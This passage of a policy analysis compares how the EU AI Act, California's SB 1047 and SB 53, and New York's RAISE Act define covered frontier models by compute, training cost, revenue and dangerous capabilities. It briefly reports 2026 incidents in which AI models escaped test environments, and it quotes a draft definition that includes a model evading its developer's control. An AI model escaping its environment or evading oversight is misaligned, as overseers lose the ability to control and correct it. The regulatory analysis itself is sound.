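- **The EU AI Act** comes closest. Crossing 10^25 creates a presumption that the provider can contest, and the main duties are to evaluate the model and assess its risks. The Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses. But cybersecurity and other duties apply whatever the evaluation finds.
- **SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act** use compute to decide who must disclose information. The second stage, in which someone judges how dangerous the model is, belongs mostly to the developer, which sets its own capability thresholds in its published framework. Neither law has a way to reach a model below the line.
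- **SB 1047** would have banned a release only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a judgement about danger. But the thresholds alone would have triggered its requirements for security and a shutdown mechanism before training began, and a developer could not have dropped them by showing that its model was harmless.

The American laws therefore rely more on the compute threshold than the EU does, although the California Report had warned against using compute by itself. SB 53's revenue test doesn't change this, because it doesn't add any models below the threshold. But the states' duties are light enough that a crude measure is tolerable. Its crudeness would matter much more if any of the states required testing or limited releases.

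### Too many ordinary models, and the dispute over 10^25

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, fast enough to go from a 10^25 run to a 10^26 run in 20 months. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has also been doubling about every two years, so runs that only the leading laboratories could once afford become routine for many companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising.

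The complaint has been strongest in the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower. In July 2025, just before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and adding a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Act already lets a provider contest its classification, but only "exceptionally" and with its notification, so the mechanism could be made broader.

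The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 September 2025. It could change the threshold on its own and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. By April 2026 it had put a review of the threshold on an internal list of priorities but had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi was by then describing the threshold as outdated, with tens of models expected to pass it within months. It was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August.

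France and Germany had an obvious commercial interest, but they also had a reasonable legal argument. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If those models improve and the threshold stays the same, the presumption applies to more and more models that lack the capabilities it presumes. Raising the threshold tenfold would probably have removed most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, though some had no numerical compute estimate.

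The argument against raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. A mid-range model of 2026 may do things that worried legislators in 2023, and under a higher threshold its provider would no longer have to check for them. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to find the model, and no designation is on record yet. Keeping the threshold low and granting rebuttals generously would preserve the notifications and spare providers of weak models the heavier duties, but officials would have to handle many more files.

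### Up or down

The argument about the 10^25 threshold is partly about its purpose. If the aim is to cover the models at the frontier, and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, the threshold should rise to 6.4 × 10^26 after three years. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, and training methods become 2.7 times more efficient each year, the threshold should fall over the same period to about 5 × 10^23, roughly 1,300 times lower than the first figure.

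Both rates are past averages and may not continue. But no single number can serve both aims for long. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities and the word "frontier" in the American laws are reasons to raise the threshold, but many people want these laws because they fear dangers such as engineered pathogens, which is a reason to lower it.

Heim and Koessler accept that it could be reasonable to lower or raise the threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. There is reason to raise it if experience shows that models just above it pose little risk, or if small companies start to cross it. Society may also learn to cope with an ability that was dangerous when it was new, for example once software companies have used AI to fix the vulnerabilities that AI can find.

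Some proposals would adjust the threshold automatically. Hooker recommends setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and using an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If the law covered the top 5% and developers released 200 models in a year, it would apply to ten. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a company couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be among them. The law would also cover ten models regardless of how many of the 200 were dangerous.

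Another option is effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for more efficient methods. If today's methods are 20 times as efficient as those of a base year, a model trained with 10^25 operations would count as 2 × 10^26. This suits a law that targets a fixed level of ability. But regulators would need to agree on a figure for efficiency, and published estimates range from about 8-fold to 22,000-fold depending on the scale at which researchers measure it. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

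### Who can change the number

The California Report recommends that any law include a way to update its numbers and to replace the measure altogether. The EU has given its executive the most power to do this. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to keep them in line with the state of the art. The article's examples of relevant developments are algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, though these may call for opposite changes to the thresholds. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states and then adopts the act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission could therefore change the figure in well under a year, so the delay so far is mostly its own choice.

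SB 1047 would have given a similar power to a state agency. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new state board. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, if the agency missed the deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency acted.

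The agency would have controlled only the compute figures. The bill fixed the cost thresholds at $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning, adjusted only for inflation. The agency could have raised the compute threshold to exclude ordinary models, but it couldn't have covered a dangerous model that was cheap to train, so its power would have done little about the problem Newsom described in his veto message.

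An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an early committee analysis from the California State Assembly. By September 2025, the bill's supporters had removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

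What remains is a duty to give advice. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year any changes it thinks three definitions need: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must take five factors into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must align with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes.
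2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. Whether people can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them.
4. How simple it is to decide who is covered.
5. Whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three closely match the practical tests in the California Report. None of the five concerns how well a definition tracks catastrophic risk. The department can still consider that, because it must assess technological developments and the scientific literature, but the statute directs it to aim the definition at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A recommendation to raise the threshold as the frontier advances would fit that instruction well, unlike one to add smaller dangerous models. Since compute also does well on simplicity and early notice, the review is more likely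 to adjust the threshold than to abandon it.

New York's amended law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The compute and revenue thresholds are in the statute, though, and a general power to carry out a law doesn't normally let an agency rewrite the law's definitions. The office can probably clarify how to count operations near the compute threshold, but changing the threshold would take another act of the legislature. The legislature has acted quickly before, replacing all the law's definitions within months of the governor signing it.

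| Law | Who can change the compute figure | How | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block | Still 10^25 |
| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, with a board's approval | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | The legislature | New statute, informed by yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
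| RAISE Act, 2026 wording | The legislature | New statute, though the state office can make rules under the existing definitions | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Letting an agency change the number makes updates faster, but a developer planning a two-year project then can't rely on the current figure. Leaving the power with the legislature gives companies more certainty and makes elected politicians responsible for the choice. However, updates then depend on the political calendar, and companies that benefit from an outdated threshold only have to block a new law to keep it.

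### California's first review

The California Department of Technology does not appear to have published its first recommendations. The state's register of mandatory reports, in California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. The department collected public comments through an online form, with separate fields for the three definitions, and considered only those it received before 1 June. Most of the year's serious incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments became public after that date, including the July break-in at Hugging Face.

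Those incidents have already widened the debate beyond training compute. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. The resulting proposals came from the Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of the thresholds. They are separate from the Department of Technology's review.

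The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under the proposal, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. If the legislature applied the baseline to every developer, small and specialised models would no longer be exempt simply because they took little compute to train. But independent testing of every model would be expensive, so legislators would probably still need a way to decide which models to test first.

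## Training cost and company revenue as criteria

California and New York have both used financial criteria to exempt smaller companies from duties that a compute threshold alone would impose. Legislators in both states first used training cost, in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and later used the revenue of the developer's whole corporate group, in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The EU has no financial criterion for classifying models.

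### The $100 million model

SB 1047 at first used only a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts that critics expected 10^26 operations to become cheap enough for the bill to cover far more than frontier models. A later amendment therefore limited the bill to models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

The California Legislature valued the compute at average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", rather than at what the developer actually paid. A company that owned its data centre or had negotiated a discount therefore couldn't avoid coverage by showing that it had paid less. The first RAISE Act used nearly the same method, but with published prices in the United States. Published prices can be well above what large customers pay, so the same training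 run might have cost more under New York's method than under California's.

New York's second monetary test made a company a "large developer" once its total spending reached $100 million. A company that had trained one ordinary frontier model automatically met this test, since that model alone had cost more than $100 million. A company that made only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have become a large developer with its seventeenth model.

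### How better chips loosen a cost test

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would therefore meet both of SB 1047's conditions.

If the next generation of chips performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations per second at the same rent, the cost falls to about $69 million, and the law no longer covers the model, even if it is identical to the first one. If strong demand then pushes the rent up to $3 an hour, the cost rises to $104 million and the model is covered again. A developer's status could therefore depend on chip rental prices when training began.

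At $2 an hour, the faster chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations per dollar, so $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations. That amount becomes the effective threshold, because a model has to exceed both the cost limit and the computing limit. If the computing a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the effective threshold reaches about 5.8 × 10^26 after four more years, while the statutory figure stays at 10^26. SB 1047's annual inflation adjustment would have raised the effective threshold slightly more.

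The cost test can be defended on the grounds that it was meant to exempt more models as computing got cheaper. After those four years, 10^26 operations would cost only about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and a law based on compute alone would apply to it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more generally that rules aimed at the most expensive training runs automatically exempt smaller developers, which helps competition. This is a good argument about regulatory burdens, but a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when it gets cheaper to train, and more people can then afford to make one like it.

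### From $100 million to $500 million in revenue

SB 53 had no monetary threshold when it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. According to the committee's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the bill's author agreed to add a minimum of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening start-ups. The committee took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, had published nine days earlier. It was also responding to the California Report's warning against relying on compute alone. The report had found monetary cost hard to compare across developers, which was a reason not to bring back SB 1047's training-cost test.

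By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gives no calculation for the $500 million, which looks like a political compromise rather than an estimate of the revenue a company needs to manage catastrophic risk.

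These changes extended the bill to some companies, although the committee describes them as narrowing it. Under the July amendments, a company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duties as a developer. The September version created a lower tier of frontier developers with no minimum revenue, so companies earning less than $100 million took on some lighter duties. Companies earning between $100 million and $500 million no longer had the heavier duties.

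New York copied both of California's tiers in 2026. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, also matches California's definition.

Neither state adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, that amount will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A fixed revenue test will cover more companies as prices rise and the industry grows, whereas the cost test would have covered fewer models as chips improved.

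### What a smaller frontier developer still has to do

The table compares the two tiers using the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the 2026 wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500m or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Basic facts only | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
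| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and compliance with its own framework |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a risk framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| File an ownership statement and share the regulator's costs (New York only) | No | Yes |
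| Civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | None specified | Up to $1m per violation, or $3m for repeat violations in New York |

The basic facts are the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A reader can't judge from these how dangerous the model is. A small developer could probably compile the list in an afternoon.

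Both states require small frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large ones. Neither act therefore sets a fine for a small developer that hides an incident, though a state attorney general might find another law to sue under. California's whistleblower rules are easier to enforce, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that New York's amended act has no such protections.

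Even for large developers, the fines no longer depend on how much a model cost to train. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $139 million model, those maximums are about $14 million and $42 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

### Hard cases for the revenue test

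A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend $2 billion a year and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and still be in the lower tier if it had nothing to sell yet, because investment isn't revenue. If it kept the model for its own use, it wouldn't have to publish even the basic facts, because that duty begins with deployment. It also wouldn't have to send summaries of internal risk to the state, although the Assembly committee justified those summaries by pointing out that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

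The revenue test's most serious flaw is that it can miss a laboratory with ample funding but little revenue, and California may be able to correct this. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly review, to aim the definition of a large frontier developer at "well-resourced" companies. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank is well resourced, so the department could recommend counting funding or spending as well as revenue.

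California and New York both add the revenue of a developer's "affiliates" to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $80 billion, or if the person who controls it also controls a car manufacturer with that much revenue. Neither act defines control, so it is less clear whether to count the revenue of a cloud company that owns 30% of the laboratory and supplies all its chips. That revenue probably doesn't count if the cloud company can't direct the laboratory's decisions.

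The affiliate rule prevents a group from staying under $500 million by moving sales to another subsidiary, but it doesn't combine the affiliates' compute. On the narrow reading of SB 53, two subsidiaries could divide a model's training so that neither is a frontier developer, just as two unrelated companies could. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover the two subsidiaries together. SB 53 has no such definition, although SB 1047 did. A California court might still treat the subsidiaries as a single developer because the scheme is so obvious.

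Both states use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier throughout 2027 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The delay could cover the year in which its models spread fastest, but the developer knows its status on the first day of each year, unless a takeover changes it. If a group with $80 billion in revenue buys the developer in June, the most natural reading is that the group's revenue from the previous year counts immediately, though the acts don't address this.

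A developer whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has no duties under either act, whatever its revenue. A company with $501 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations therefore has all the duties, while a company with $50 billion in revenue has none if its largest model was trained with 9.9 × 10^25.

California and New York can treat universities differently. Suppose a private university in New York earns $6 billion a year, mostly from its hospitals, and trains a frontier model for academic research. New York exempts that work, but California has no academic exemption, so the university would be a large frontier developer there if California's law applies to it at all.

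### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and propose that the law apply to companies based on the size of their AI effort, without any test of their models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If they spent enough, this would include a laboratory with no sales and a developer whose training compute falls just under 10^26 operations. Because the clause counts planned spending, it would also cover a fast-growing company a year earlier than a test based only on past spending.

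They argue in part that models are a poor unit for the law to regulate. Developers now combine many small models into systems that can do more than one large model, and a powerful model may help design a successor that needs much less training compute. Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee.

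Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than like drug manufacturing. A drug changes little once a company has made it, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's products change quickly, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution. Regulating the company also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could report any major new capabilities it had found at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to increase its models' capabilities substantially.

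SB 53 partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It requires large developers to describe their internal governance and their security for unreleased models, but in a framework that applies only to frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company's powerful model with no dangerous biological knowledge and a small model that has such knowledge could together pose a risk that neither poses alone. SB 53 does not require a framework for the small model. Its whistleblower rules are closer to the proposal because they protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of the developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

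Companies might try to evade a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Differences in honest accounting may be a bigger problem. If a company buys $2.4 billion of chips and uses them for three years, its spending could be counted as $2.4 billion in the first year or $800 million in each of the three, and only the first method puts it over the threshold. Unlike revenue, spending on broadly capable AI is not a standard accounting figure, so regulators would need detailed rules for counting it.

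The California Report cautioned against company-wide thresholds in general because they can miss small developers with influential models and catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cited this passage against SB 53, arguing that the bill should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. SB 53 largely avoids the second problem, because it covers a big company only if the company also exceeds 10^26 operations in training a model. The first problem is real, but the groups' example, DeepSeek, doesn't show that the revenue test causes it. The main training run of DeepSeek-V3 used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so removing the revenue test alone would not have brought that model under the law.

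Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but worry about personal liberty and doubt such limits would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They would still want special rules for the largest developers, because those developers' systems are likely to show new dangers first.

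## Dangerous capabilities in the American laws

Legislators care most about whether a model can help cause a disaster, which compute, cost and revenue measure only indirectly. California's legislature twice drafted a bill that included a term for such abilities, but removed the term before the final vote each time. The enacted laws in California and New York leave each large frontier developer to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards.

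### "Hazardous capability" in SB 1047

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener on 7 February 2024, SB 1047 used capability both to cover models and to exempt them. The California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on commonly used benchmarks. It also covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability", so a developer could not avoid the law by making its model fail a single test.

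A March amendment clarified that the comparison was with a model trained on that much compute in 2024. This would have kept the threshold fixed, unlike the EU's relative test of high-impact capabilities. As training methods improved, developers would have needed steadily less compute to reach that threshold.

To exempt some models, the bill defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed autonomously, and other threats of comparable severity. The definition included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them. This provision would have mattered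 most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can modify it.

A developer that could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such a capability, with a margin for safety, was exempt from most of the bill's duties. It could do this before training by showing that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a model already cleared or a model the bill did not cover that clearly had no hazardous capability. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination". The California Legislature renamed it a "limited duty exemption" in the version of 16 April and made it optional.

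### Why the legislature removed it

A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition of a covered model meant. It also argued that smaller or weaker models can be more dangerous than larger and better ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 2 April, agreed that the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. Wiener promised to clarify the definition. The committee's question about benchmarks was a good one, and the EU appears not to have answered it yet for its own test of high-impact capabilities.

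After the Senate had passed the bill, the version of 5 June replaced the performance clause with the $100 million cost test. A model now had to meet two conditions, where previously meeting either of two had been enough. *SB 1047 is weakened*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objected that a law designed to get stronger over time would now get weaker. Some commenters thought the change was minor because they expected the first hazardous models to be very expensive. The bill would still cover those models, and the government would have time to respond before the cost of one fell to $100 million. That is plausible for the first dangerous model, but it relies on a later legislature to deal with the cheaper ones that follow.

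The Chamber also criticized the exemption as a catch-22, because a developer would have to test a model to clear it but couldn't train the model until it was cleared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill did not require clearance before training. A developer that couldn't clear its model in advance could put safeguards in place, train the model and then test it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) agreed with the Chamber and called it confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it exists. It added that exempting some models above the compute threshold made little sense because the bill assumed all such models were inherently risky. The committee's amendments removed the exemption and the term "hazardous capability". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the next version of the bill to 20 June.

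The Chamber had overstated its case, since a developer can forecast a model's abilities from smaller models, as providers in the EU may do when they contest a classification. But removing the exemption left the developer of a large but harmless model with no way out of the bill's duties. The exemption would have partly addressed Newsom's complaint, in his September veto message, that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

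The comparison built into "hazardous capability" was a more serious weakness. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that a robot that went on a stabbing spree might not count as having such a capability, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. A model evaluator commenting on *SB 1047 is weakened* worried about gradual change. The 5 June version compared a model with what people could do using exempt models, so each newly exempt model would have raised the baseline. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time, and each of five successive models raises that chance by a tenth of its previous value. No model is much more dangerous than the one before it, but with the fifth the attacker succeeds about 16% of the time.

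After 20 June the bill referred only to critical harm, and capability no longer affected which models it covered. Developers still had to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing critical harm.

### "Dangerous capability" in SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, brought the idea back under another name. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "dangerous capability" as a foundation model's capacity to do any of four things:

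- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- conduct or assist in a cyberattack
- do something, with limited human intervention, that would be extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Compute still determined which companies had duties, but those duties also covered a large developer's other foundation models, including ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol if it explained how it identified models that posed no material catastrophic risk. For example, a large developer that had fine-tuned a small chatbot on virology papers would have had to include the chatbot in its protocol or publish its grounds for leaving it out. It was sensible to use compute to select the companies and an assessment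 of danger to select the models.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to go further, because leading companies already used capability thresholds. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its models were close to its "high risk" threshold for biology. The committee argued that thresholds show when a model needs safeguards, and that outside experts can test a model against them to check the developer's claims. Wiener agreed to amendments that would have required developers to disclose their thresholds and report when a model reached one.

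The legislature had removed much of this by the 5 September version. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it had merged "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The table compares the July proposal with the law that Newsom signed.

| | Committee amendments, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All of a large developer's foundation models, unless it explains an exclusion | Frontier models only |
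| Description of thresholds | "In specific detail", with the action the developer will take at each one | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing them |
| First time a model reaches a threshold | Report to the Attorney General within 15 days | No separate report |
| When the developer releases a model | Publish whether it reached a threshold and what the developer did | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
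| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send the state confidential summaries |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |

Merging the two definitions also narrowed the range of abilities covered. Under the July draft, a model had a dangerous capability if it could "assist in a cyberattack". Under the enacted definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. A model that makes a human hacker ten times as productive would meet the July definition but not the cyberattack clause in the final law.

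### What California and New York require

The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds may have several tiers. The framework must also describe how the developer applies safeguards based on the results and reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

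The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The statute sets no threshold of its own, prescribes no test, and doesn't require a developer to delay a release when a model reaches a threshold.

Developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. For example, a company's framework might rule out releasing any model above its cyberattack threshold until outsiders have tested it. If the company released such a model without outside testing, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework had promised only to "take outside views into account", there would be little to enforce, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

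New York's law may require more specific disclosure than California's. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* lists the same topics, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. "Handles" suggests actual practice, whereas California's word, "approaches", could refer to a general philosophy. A company might satisfy California by explaining that it sets thresholds after consulting biologists and reviewing the scientific literature. In New York it would probably also have to explain what the thresholds are and how it tests for them.

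California's July draft would have required "specific detail". California dropped that requirement, and New York restored part of it. Neither state defines how much detail is enough. Nearly every large frontier developer will have duties in both states from 1 January 2027, so companies will probably write one framework that meets New York's standard.

Both states also allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This is reasonable for some tests, since a published set of questions about growing pathogens could help an attacker. But outsiders can't check a threshold that has been redacted. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

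### Two companies' thresholds

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted thresholds from Google and OpenAI that predate SB 53 but show how differently companies can measure danger. Google's "critical capability level" for cyberattacks is based on how much an attacker saves. A model reaches it if it significantly assists with high-impact attacks and reduces their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). OpenAI's threshold for biology is based on who can carry out an attack, since it concerns whether a model can "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

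A threshold based on cost and one based on help to novices can give opposite results for the same danger. Suppose an attack on a hospital network costs a team of experts $500,000, and a new model lets a novice do it for $100,000. The cost has fallen fivefold, so the model is below a tenfold cost threshold but exceeds the novice threshold. Another model might cut the experts' cost to $25,000 but help no one else. It would exceed the cost threshold, because the reduction is twentyfold, but not the novice threshold. Two companies that each follow their own framework could therefore disagree about which of these models needs stronger safeguards.

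The thresholds don't match the statute closely either. OpenAI's wording includes no number of casualties, and Google's covers help to human attackers, which SB 53's cyberattack clause leaves out. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a test can measure whether a novice completes a laboratory procedure but not how many people would die as a result. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, thought that bill's $500 million damage figure would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. Developers therefore need a measurable substitute, and SB 53 lets them choose both the measure and the level.

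Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model helps novices "meaningfully" unless the framework also specifies a test and a passing score. This potential for disagreement weakens the committee's argument that outside experts can check a developer's claims against its thresholds.

### Who should set the thresholds

The California Report, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, says frontier laboratories have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Developers can also revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The Chamber of Commerce predicted in 2024 that SB 1047's thresholds would be obsolete within a year, which was a reason to keep detailed capability tests out of the statute. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for future regulation,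 and notes that much of it codifies what the major companies already claim to do.

California's legislators wrote in their findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but reports are hardly standardised if each company chooses its own measure. Thresholds may converge if a respected body publishes good standards, because frameworks must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. But the law doesn't require any company to adopt those standards.

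Companies can also change their thresholds. Suppose a model reaches a company's biology threshold on 1 March. The company raises the threshold on 2 March and releases the model the next day. Both states require it to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so it has until 1 April. Neither state requires the justification to be good. The company could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General could reply that the old version was still the public one, so any statement that the company was following its published framework was misleading. The law is unclear on which argument is right.

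The argument for letting companies revise their thresholds is that they need to correct ones set too high or too low. A threshold may be too low, for example, because a test overstated what a model could do outside the laboratory. That is a good reason to allow revisions, but not to let a company publish them after the release they affect.

Self-assessment is a problem even if the thresholds never change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared it to letting students grade their own exams. The committee proposed audits in which auditors would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol. They would also have checked whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices, which would have discouraged vague drafting. They would not have judged whether a threshold was too high. The committee delayed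 the requirement until 2030 because commenters on the California Report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards. California later dropped the audits, but Illinois now requires them annually.

The California Report expects publicity to help strengthen developers' safety measures. If developers disclose their measures and third parties verify them, companies with weak measures will attract scrutiny, and competition may become a "race to the top". SB 53 requires disclosure but not third-party verification. Brookings asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate", and publicity will have little effect if they are too vague to compare.

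California could require developers to make their thresholds measurable and justify them to the state, much as the EU's code of practice does for its four listed risks. The law itself would not need to specify any numbers. California could also revive the July 2025 proposal that developers report the first time a model reaches one of their thresholds. This would be little extra work for developers, because they would already have run the test, and the state would learn of a dangerous capability before anyone had used it to cause harm.

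## The size and kind of harm that makes a risk critical or catastrophic

Large frontier developers in California and New York choose their own capability thresholds, but those thresholds have to relate to the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. An event meets that definition only if it does enough harm and a model contributes to it in one of the listed ways. A factory explosion that kills 300 people doesn't count if the model's part in it isn't on the list, and a nerve-gas attack that injures 20 people and damages little property doesn't count, even if a model gave expert help, because the harm is too small.

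The table compares the definitions in the California Legislature's SB 1047, the 2025 wording of the RAISE Act as printed by the New York State Senate, and SB 53 as enacted by California. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) repeats the SB 53 definition almost word for word, so the two current laws share a column.

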